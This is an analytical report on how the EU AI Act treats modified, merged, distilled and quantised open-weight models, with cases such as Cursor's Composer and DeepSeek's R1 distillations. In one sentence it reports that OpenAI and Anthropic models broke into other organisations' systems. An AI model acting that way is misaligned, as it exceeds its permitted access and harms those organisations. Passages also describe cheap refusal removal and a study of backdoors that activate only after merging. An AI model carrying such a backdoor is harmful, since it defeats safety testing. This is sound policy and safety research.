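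The original developer remains responsible for the base model, and for a systemic-risk model that should include foreseeable modifications by others. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible for their changes because the original developer could not have foreseen the effects, which implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes. Researchers have been cheaply removing refusals from open-weight models since 2023, so a developer that publishes such a model can reasonably be expected to foresee that others will do the same.

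An original developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, also promises to update its documentation when relevant information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. Orrick notes that the Code's documentation form and the Commission's template for the training summary both call for information about modified or fine-tuned models. But the Act does not require a modifier to tell the original developer anything.

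Orrick suggests that the original developer write the missing duty into its contracts, requiring customers to report their modifications, accept audits, limit what they change and cover any resulting fines. This could work for a company that licenses its model to a few dozen businesses, but people who download open weights may never be in contact with the developer. A developer that attached such conditions to its licence could also lose the Act's open-source exemptions. So many new Qwen derivatives appear every day that Alibaba could not keep documentation of them current even if every uploader cooperated.

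### Cursor's Composer models

The clearest public example of a modification above the one-third threshold is Composer 2, a coding model from a company that keeps its weights private. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched the model in March 2026 without disclosing that it was built from Kimi K2.5. Kimi employees examined the model and worked out its origin, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

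Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, then said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model had come from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, Dataconomy reports. By that estimate, Cursor added about three times the original compute, nine times as much as the criterion requires. Composer 2.5, released in May, also started from the same version of Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts the company's share of the compute at 85 per cent, which is 5.7 times the original compute and 17 times what the criterion requires.

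Some of this compute may not count. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Part of the second phase's compute is used to generate the attempts. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and it is debatable whether generating the attempts qualifies. Cursor has not published a breakdown, but Composer 2 would reach the threshold even if only a ninth of Cursor's added compute counted, and Composer 2.5 would even if only a seventeenth did.

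More seriously, Composer 2 may be a systemic-risk model even though its base, Kimi K2.5, was not presumed to be one. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so its two rounds of training took roughly 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the presumption's threshold of 10^25. If that was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, the total was about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission includes the compute used to train the original weights when it decides whether a modified model is in the systemic-risk class, so the presumption would apply to Composer 2.

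This is an estimate, because Cursor has published only shares of compute and the formula leaves out some of Moonshot's training. The conclusion does not depend much on the details. If Robinson's quarter referred only to the second round of Kimi's training, the total would still be about 1.2 × 10^25. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor attributed 7.5 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5 per cent to Kimi K2.5. These equal shares match the nearly equal token counts, which suggests that Cursor included both rounds and made a similar calculation.

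Cursor could reply that a specialised coding model is not general-purpose. The AI Office's April draft gave a model trained only on code as an example where the developer might argue this. But the final guidelines omit the example, and Composer began as a general model trained on all kinds of text. Cursor could also argue that Composer does not match the most advanced models, but Cursor's technical report describes Composer 2 as "a frontier-level coding model".

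Keeping the weights private makes no difference to the test, because a company that builds its own model into a product and sells the product in the EU has placed the model on the market there. Cursor's arrangement with Moonshot doesn't seem to change who the modifier is either. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. The Commission asks whether the modifier acted on the original developer's behalf and who controlled the weights. Cursor was developing its own product, but Fireworks' part in the training could make it less clear who controlled the weights.

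If Cursor is a provider, it must publish at least a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed. Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the rule applies to Composer.

Repeated changes are also a problem for the rule. Cursor trains Composer on feedback from live users and releases an improved version several times a day. Each update is presumably small. Orrick's lawyers note that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up, and they advise companies to keep a running total. That seems prudent, since a company could otherwise make an unlimited change in small steps.

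A compute rule is good at detecting modifications like Composer. A company spent a large budget on making a model better at programming, and a regulator has good reason to ask what resulted. By contrast, the person who removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200 used about 1,500 times less compute than the threshold. Even for Composer, the evidence came from outsiders who identified the base model and an executive who then volunteered a number. If a modifier conceals the base model, a regulator has nothing to compare the added compute with.

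### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a provider to recall a model, although that would achieve little once the weights are public.

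The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September, which seems to be when the Commission publicly confirmed the requests, and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training summary, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

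Publicly known enforcement has concentrated on developers' own models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to the summary in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). There are no public reports of a fine under these rules, or of a request to a company for modifying someone else's model.

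The AI Office will probably talk to modifiers before penalising them, since it intends to continue its technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers where these are not enough. In 2026 it published answers to questions from businesses, including some about fine-tuned models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that responsibility may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the result. Mätzler notes that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Given how Composer's origin came to light, the Office may be most likely to learn of an undeclared base model through these channels.

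The Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* when experience or technology requires it, but it does not appear to have changed the one-third rule. In April 2026 its web page for the guidelines mentioned no revision. The same month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. Anyone who heavily modifies an open-weight model among them takes on the full systemic-risk duties. If the Commission raised the threshold, the fallback for systemic-risk models would rise in proportion, because it is defined as a third of that threshold.

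## Merged, distilled and compressed models under the European rule

The one-third rule is simplest to apply when an outsider trains one base model on more data. A merge starts from at least two models, and neither merging nor quantising involves training. In distillation, most of the compute behind the student model's new skills may have gone into a different model. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out how to count compute and covers some of these cases. But its rule on merging refers only to the total that decides whether a model is in the systemic-risk class, so it is unclear whether the rule also decides who becomes a provider.

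### How merging works

The simplest way to merge two models is to average them weight by weight. A 2025 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS presented this as the core approach to merging. If a weight is 0.56 in a model fine-tuned on maths and 0.47 in one fine-tuned on medicine, it becomes 0.515 in the merged model. The average can also favour one model over the other.

Another method, task arithmetic, requires models fine-tuned from the same base. The software subtracts the base from each of them to find what the fine-tuning changed, multiplies each difference by a chosen scale, and adds the results to the base:

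new weights = base + sum of [scale × (fine-tuned weights − base)]

If the base weight in the example was 0.50, the maths training raised it by 0.06 and the medical training lowered it by 0.03. With both scales set to 1, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03, or 0.53. With both set to 0.5, it is 0.515, the same as the plain average. A negative scale removes some of what a model learned in fine-tuning.

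Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a given weight still has roughly the same function in both models. Two models trained separately from scratch may store the same skill in quite different weights, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers and usually produces a poor model.

Merging two fine-tuned models by task arithmetic takes six operations per weight: two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 4.8 × 10^10 operations, the same as training it on one token.

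### What a merge inherits

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods passed on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which models are merged.

If all the source models refuse harmful requests, the merged model usually does too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models, and they complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests. This was an easy test because the requests were not disguised. Attacks on the models showed that weaknesses in the shared base model carried over to the merges. The original developer's test results can therefore still be useful after a merge, since a flaw in the base model may affect every model built from it.

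Merging a chat model with the raw model it came from weakens its safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. As the raw model's share of the merge grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the raw model's level, roughly 43 to 60 per cent. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62 per cent. The researchers argue that these merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model. That is reasonable for this kind of merge, but it doesn't cover a merge of two specialised models whose skills nobody has combined before.

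Adding a safe model to a merge can make the result safer but weaken its other abilities. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in which a merge of the base model, a coding model and a multilingual model scored 73.75 per cent on safety. Adding a fourth model that specialised in safety raised this to 83.33, although that model alone scored 100. The coding score fell from 78.30 to 71.60 and the multilingual score from 54.35 to 53.20.

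That safety specialist was part of a simulated attack in a paper about models with a hidden flaw that takes effect only after merging. Someone who tested such a model on its own could find nothing wrong, so whoever merges it would have to test the result. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends testing the safety of merged models at different levels of capability, because they may be safer at some levels than at others.

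### How the guidelines count compute

The European Commission counts compute in two ways. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, it counts training compute, which means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and for models already in it, the Commission uses cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

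| Compute used for | Cumulative compute | Ordinary general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Counts | Counts |
| Training the weights that go into a merge | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Does not count |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count | Does not count |

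Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute used to generate all 100 in its cumulative total. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer can leave that compute out, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public material. A developer near the threshold could therefore reduce its official total by publishing the data, without changing the model.

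The exclusion for distillation covers only the compute used to train the parent. The compute used to run the parent to produce private training data still counts towards the cumulative total. Someone who buys those outputs from a company with a closed model may have to guess how much compute generated them, since the company may not disclose the model's size.

### Merging two fine-tuned versions of one base

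Suppose two people each fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens, and a third person merges the results. Training the base model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and each fine-tuning run took 4.8 × 10^18.

The guidelines count "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" toward the cumulative total. They do not specify how to count compute when the merged models share a base. Adding up each model's full total would count the base twice and give about 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the base once gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

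Counting the training once is a much better interpretation, because it happened only once. Developers also often average several saved copies from a single training run, and counting the run again for each copy would multiply the total for no good reason. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned for the Commission's research service, notes that merging parallel branches of training is standard practice at some companies.

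The choice doesn't change the class of an 8-billion-parameter model, since both totals fall between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but it could for a larger one. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If someone merged two lightly fine-tuned versions of it, counting the base twice would give 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would presume that the merged model posed systemic risk.

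Whether the person who made the merge becomes a provider depends on how much compute the modification used. If one fine-tuned model is treated as the original, the modification could be the merging alone, which involves no training, or it could also include fine-tuning the second model, which used 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Both amounts are far below a third of the original model's compute.

The modification would exceed a third of the original model's training compute only if it counted all the compute used to train the second model, including its base. In that case, nearly everyone who merged two versions of the same base would become a provider. The European Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, since it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

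### Merging two independently trained models

Suppose two companies have each trained a 70-billion-parameter model of the same design from scratch, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP per model. Neither model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. An outsider downloads both and averages them, which takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. At the rate in the Commission's worked example, a single chip would do this arithmetic in less than a thousandth of a second.

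Read literally, the annex gives the merge a cumulative compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merge is presumed to pose systemic risk. The annex is fairly clear on this because it counts the training compute of the combined weights and makes no exception for merges that perform no better than the models they came from.

The compute presumption is a bad guide here. Erben and colleagues use this situation to illustrate a weakness of compute thresholds, because merging two independently trained models could add up their compute but will not increase their capabilities in proportion. They recommend specific guidance on such cases and propose raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep this merge well outside the class.

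The guidelines do not settle whether the outsider is the merged model's provider. The answer depends on whether the compute used to train the second model counts as compute used for the modification.

There are some good arguments for counting the second model's compute. The annex already counts it towards the merged model's total, and it would be odd if that compute belonged neither to the original model nor to the modification. The Commission chose the one-third threshold because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and adding another company's model might do so. In task arithmetic, the difference the software adds is the sum of the updates from the second model's training, so the compute behind them arguably contributed directly to the new weights. If the second model's compute counts, the modification's compute equals 100 per cent of the original model's,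 and the outsider is a provider with the full systemic-risk duties.

The wording favours the view that averaging two finished models does not make someone a new provider, because averaging uses no training compute. The European Commission refers to training compute "used for the modification", and its FAQ to a modification that "uses" more than a third of the original compute. The duties also fit this case badly, because a new provider must summarise the data used in its modification, and someone who did not train the second model may know nothing about its data.

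The guidelines are also written for a single original model, and they contain no rule for choosing one when a merge has several. If one model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other took 1.5 × 10^24, the modification's compute would be either 25 per cent or 400 per cent of the original's, depending on which model the person merging them called the original.

On balance, it seems better to count only training done by the person who makes the merge, or by someone acting for them. A company that used a lot of compute to train a second model and then merged it into a published one would still have to count that compute. The drawback is that if an outsider merged two companies' models, the result would be presumed to pose systemic risk but would have no provider under the compute criterion, because each company's duties cover only its own model and the outsider has used no training compute.

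The Commission could still use its general test and treat the outsider as a provider if the merge significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk. That would be sensible, because the duties would apply when a merge produced something new but not when it produced a model worse than either original.

### DeepSeek's R1 distillations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning published Qwen and Llama models on text generated with R1. DeepSeek was the original developer of R1 but a downstream modifier of Qwen and Llama. The release came before the AI Act's duties for providers began, so it only illustrates how the current rules would work.

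One of the six started from a Llama model of the same size as the running example, also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold was again 5 trillion. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples. To reach the threshold, each example would have had to supply more than 6 million tokens, counting repeats, so the modification was clearly far below it.

Without the exclusion for the parent model's training, R1's training would have counted as part of the modification, and DeepSeek would have become the provider of the distilled model. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 14 times the one-third threshold for the Llama model.

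The compute used to generate the examples doesn't count here, because the Llama model was not in the systemic-risk class and generating text does not update its weights. Counting it would make little difference. R1 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to generate each token, at two operations per active parameter. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek had discarded nine out of ten, generating them all would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, just over 1 per cent of the threshold.

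So the text makes clear how to count the compute, but it leaves some doubt about whether DeepSeek would be a provider under the general test. Training on another model's outputs can greatly improve capabilities with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 45 to 68 per cent. The fine-tuning used about 2 per cent of the original training compute, so the compute criterion would barely reflect the change.

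The law firm DLA Piper has seen similar cases in practice. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities, with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. It concludes that a significant change could occur well below the threshold. If so, DeepSeek could be a provider under the general test but not under the FAQ.

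Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned about this problem in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, several months before the guidelines appeared. They estimated that reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommended that regulators account for this. On that estimate, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might perform like a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25. The Commission instead let developers leave the parent's training compute out of the count. This makes counting easier for the student's developer, who may be unable to find out the parent's compute, but it leaves the loophole open. New York's legislators, by contrast, addressed distillation by name.

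The rules may apply differently when a company distils its own model. The European Commission mentions distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques a provider may use in developing a single model. Under the lifecycle rule, a smaller version that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model might therefore fall under the duties for the larger one. But if the smaller model was trained from scratch, one could argue that it is a new model because it had a large pre-training run of its own.

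The annex does not settle whether a parent and its distilled student are the same model. It excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the Commission thinks they can be. If they are the same model, the company already has duties for the student, regardless of how much compute the student's own training used. If they are separate models, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the systemic-risk class unless it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. An outsider who distilled the same parent would have a stronger case that its student is a separate model, because its work is not part of the parent's lifecycle.

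DLA Piper goes further, writing that anyone who distils or quantises a model must take the original's compute into account, so that smaller versions of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose. That may be right for a company's versions of its own model, because of the lifecycle rule, but it conflicts with the annex when an outsider trains a student model from scratch.

### Quantised copies

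DLA Piper's interpretation works better for quantisation, because a quantised copy is made directly from the original weights. When an outsider publishes a 4-bit version of a Qwen model, the copy is still the product of all the compute Alibaba used. It remains a general-purpose model if the original was one, and a copy of a systemic-risk model should keep that classification.

Quantising a model without further training uses no training compute, so an uploader cannot meet the one-third criterion this way, however many quantised versions they upload. Some quantisation methods include a little further training to repair the loss of precision, and those operations count like any others. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a higher-precision one.

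The uploader is unlikely to become a provider under the general test either, because a good quantised copy behaves much like the original and is usually slightly less capable. The AI Act also defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU. If the copy is legally still the same model, the original developer has already placed it on the market.

The best argument for treating quantisation as significant is that it can extend a model's reach, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A smaller file lets people run the model on machines that could not hold the original. But any developer of an open-weight model can foresee that others will compress it, often within days. The developer can also make and test a 4-bit copy before release, using very little compute compared with training.

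## Universities, hobbyists and small firms under European rules

Few modifiers become providers under the one-third rule, but individuals and small organisations can be among them. If the original developer has kept its training compute private, reaching the fallback threshold for an ordinary base model costs only about $38,000 in chip time at the price assumed earlier. Suppose a university group, a hobbyist and a firm of twelve people have each retrained such a model past that threshold. The university group publishes its weights alongside a paper. The hobbyist, who paid for the chips with donations, also publishes weights. The firm sells access to its version.

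The AI Act has no general exemption for small releasers. An early version had a "small-scale provider" category, but legislators removed it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). To avoid or reduce their obligations, small releasers therefore have to rely on the definition of placing a model on the market, the exclusions for research, or the exemption for open-source models.

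### Supply in the course of a commercial activity

A provider's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. The current text of the Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as supplying the model there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market, for instance when a company does so to attract customers. The European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and it treats the uploader, not the site, as the provider. The Blue Guide is more useful for deciding whether an upload is commercial. Under its test, a supply is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context, which depends on how regular the supplies are, what the product is and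 what the supplier intends. Non-profit bodies can meet this test, but in principle occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not.

The firm is plainly supplying its model commercially. The hobbyist probably is not, although someone who uploads a new version every week for a large following is no longer an occasional supplier. The AI Act has no rule on donations. The nearest guidance is in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on secure software that largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Under its recitals, accepting donations is not commercial if the developer does not intend to make a profit, but donations above the project's costs are a sign of commerce. By that standard, a hobbyist who raises $38,000 and spends it on chips is not acting commercially. One who gives donors early access to the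 model is closer to charging a price.

The university group also has a good argument, at least if public money paid for the work. When the Commission raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, it explained that some of its smaller examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That helps the group's case but does not exempt it, because its model is above the new threshold. The argument is weaker if a company sponsored the work for use in its own products. The coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, so a university that leads a project with industrial partners could have to meet the provider's duties for a model that mainly benefits those partners.

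### Research and prototypes

Two of the Act's research exclusions protect a developer only before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until they go on the market. The twelve-person firm can rely on both exclusions while it builds its model, but loses them when it starts selling.

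Article 2(6) has no such time limit. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The university group can invoke it, but "sole purpose" is hard to prove once anyone can download the weights and use them for anything.

A research-only licence would strengthen that argument, but it would also disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. If the group then failed to persuade the Commission that the model was purely for research and that its release was not commercial, it would have to meet all of a provider's ordinary duties for its modification. The research argument is weaker with an open licence, but the group can expect to need at most a copyright policy and a training summary. A cautious university lawyer might therefore recommend an open licence, even if the researchers would rather share the model only with colleagues.

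Under Recital 109, people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes should not need to comply, though they should be encouraged to do so voluntarily. That would cover both hobbyists and universities. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and no article contains an exemption this broad.

### What the open-source exemption removes

A releaser who does count as a provider can still use the exemption in Article 53(2), and the matching exemption in Article 54(6) from the duty to appoint a representative.

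| Duty | No exemption | Open-source exemption | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

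The Commission keeps the two copyright-related duties because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. These duties may be the hardest for a hobbyist to meet. Training an 8-billion-parameter model up to the fallback threshold takes about 690 billion tokens, most of which probably come from web pages that other people collected. The copyright policy must provide for identifying and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining.

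To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. Many uploads would fail this requirement, since Erfan and colleagues found that descriptions of limitations on Hugging Face were sparse or missing.

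The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission accepts terms that require users to credit the author or to share later versions on the same conditions. It rejects non-commercial licences, bans on redistribution, and terms that require a further licence above a certain number of users. A licence can contain safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public, if the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

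The provider must not make money from access to the model, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A licence that is free for academics but not for businesses counts as monetisation. So does offering a model only on the provider's own website if users have to pay or see paid advertisements. Requiring personal data for access also counts, unless the provider uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. A university that asks for names and email addresses before a download should therefore not use them to promote its other projects.

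The firm does not qualify if it only sells access. It could qualify by publishing the weights under an open licence and still selling an optional hosted version, because the Commission allows paid services alongside a freely available model. The Commission also allows premium versions, but a premium model with private weights would not itself meet the conditions. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation, but the EU defines a microenterprise as having fewer than ten staff, and this firm has three too many to meet that definition.

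### When the base model's licence is restrictive

Someone who modifies a model cannot grant rights they do not have. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires a separate licence for companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. The Commission rejects this kind of limit. Anyone who redistributes a modified version of Llama 3 must pass on the same agreement, so if the three releasers had started from Llama 3, none of them would qualify, even if they did not want to restrict anyone.

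Whether a modifier qualifies can vary within one family of models. Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache licence but the 3-billion-parameter version under a research licence that bars commercial use, so of the two, only the larger model can be modified by someone who wants to qualify. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a less clear case because its licence requires products above a certain number of users or level of revenue to display the model's name. The Commission allows attribution requirements but objects to restrictions that depend on scale. A merge is bound by the licences of all its parent models, so one restrictive licence disqualifies it.

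Changing the licence label on an upload does not remove the base model's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive from one generation of models to the next, often in breach of the parent model's terms. An uploader who trusts such a label may believe a model qualifies when it does not. Publishing only an adapter, under the modifier's own licence, might avoid the problem. But the adapter is useless without the restricted base model, and the Commission has not said whether it would consider the two separately.

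Losing the exemption affects modifiers less than original developers, because modifiers only have to document their own changes. For a hobbyist outside the EU, finding and paying a representative in the EU may be a greater burden than the documentation.

### Fines and paperwork for small firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does almost nothing for small firms that provide general-purpose models, although it was meant to make the AI Act simpler and cheaper to follow. It entered into force in July 2026.

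The amending regulation reduces paperwork for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Small and medium-sized firms can use a shorter form for these systems' technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. The regulation does not change the articles that set out model providers' duties, and it does not suspend or defer those duties, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Recital 109 of the AI Act calls for simplified ways for small firms to comply, but a provider cannot rely on a recital to omit something an article requires.

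The lower limits on fines for small firms also do not cover providers of general-purpose models. For most breaches of the Act, a small or medium-sized firm can be fined up to a percentage of its turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extends this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, as part of a package that Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes as flexibility previously reserved for smaller firms. Fines for providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101, which the Omnibus does not change. That article limits fines to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for firms of every size.

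If the twelve-person firm has a turnover of €2 million, 3 per cent of that is €60,000, but the Commission could in theory fine it €15 million, more than seven years' sales. A fine that large would be very unlikely, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The limit still matters to an investor or insurer who has to consider the worst case.

The Omnibus adds to small releasers' exposure by making breaches of one of the Act's duties punishable by a fine. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and help it will provide. The Act exempts free and open-source tools from this duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. An uploader may never hear from the companies that use its model, so it is unclear how it could comply.

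### Bans with no size or compute threshold

Some rules apply to an altered model because of what it produces, regardless of how much compute its maker used. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

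The ban applies to suppliers if their system is intended to generate such material. It also applies if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and generating such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification". The ban can therefore cover general-purpose image generators as well as apps built for the purpose.

Whether the ban covers published weights is less clear. It covers AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that reading, someone who uploads only an adapter for undressing people in photographs has not supplied a banned system, while someone who builds it into an app has. However, the legislators wrote that the corrective measures expected of a supplier depend on how it distributes the system, and gave "open-source releases" as an example.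 The Act's exemption for open-source systems also does not cover banned practices. A download that combines weights with a working interface is therefore probably covered. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and these could settle whether the ban covers weights alone.

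The ban has no size threshold, but it does not cover everyone. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a nudification tool for free may not be placing it on the market. The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of deployers excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of these cases therefore fall to criminal law.

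The original developer's responsibility depends on how courts interpret "significant technical modification". Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards costs little but has a large effect. If courts judge significance by cost, the developer of an open image generator may have to prevent changes that anyone can make cheaply. If they judge it by effect, responsibility falls on whoever made the change. The second reading seems more natural because the developer cannot monitor or correct copies that other people have altered.

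The British offence covers a narrower subject but applies to people further down the supply chain. It is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is now law, although new offences in British Acts often take effect only when ministers bring them into force. The bill that the government introduced in February 2025 set a maximum sentence of five years for making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images.

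The bill's definition included information in electronic form, so it could cover a set of weights or an adapter even without an app around it. The offence did not depend on commercial activity. It covered a person who fine-tuned an ordinary image model for abuse but not the model's original developer, because a model that someone could misuse was not "made or adapted" for that purpose.

A ban this broad creates a problem for researchers who test models for the ability it targets. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection bodies run such tests. The European Union instead relies on defences in national law, which its legislators expected to cover testing whether a system complies with the ban.

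Breaching the EU ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, which makes it €140,000 for the twelve-person firm. The same firm could in theory be fined over a hundred times as much for failing to publish a training summary.

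### Whether to exempt releasers by size

Supporters of exemptions point out that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a copyright policy and a training summary cost €10,000 in staff and lawyers' time. That is about a quarter of what the hobbyist spent on chips, 0.5 per cent of the twelve-person firm's annual turnover, and a millionth of the turnover of a company with €10 billion in sales. If volunteers give up over these costs, the large companies the law was aimed at will have fewer competitors.

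Slater gives an example from outside AI. A 2025 California law required operating systems to collect users' ages, which made sense for Apple or Microsoft but not for volunteer projects that have no user accounts. Legislators responded by excluding anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

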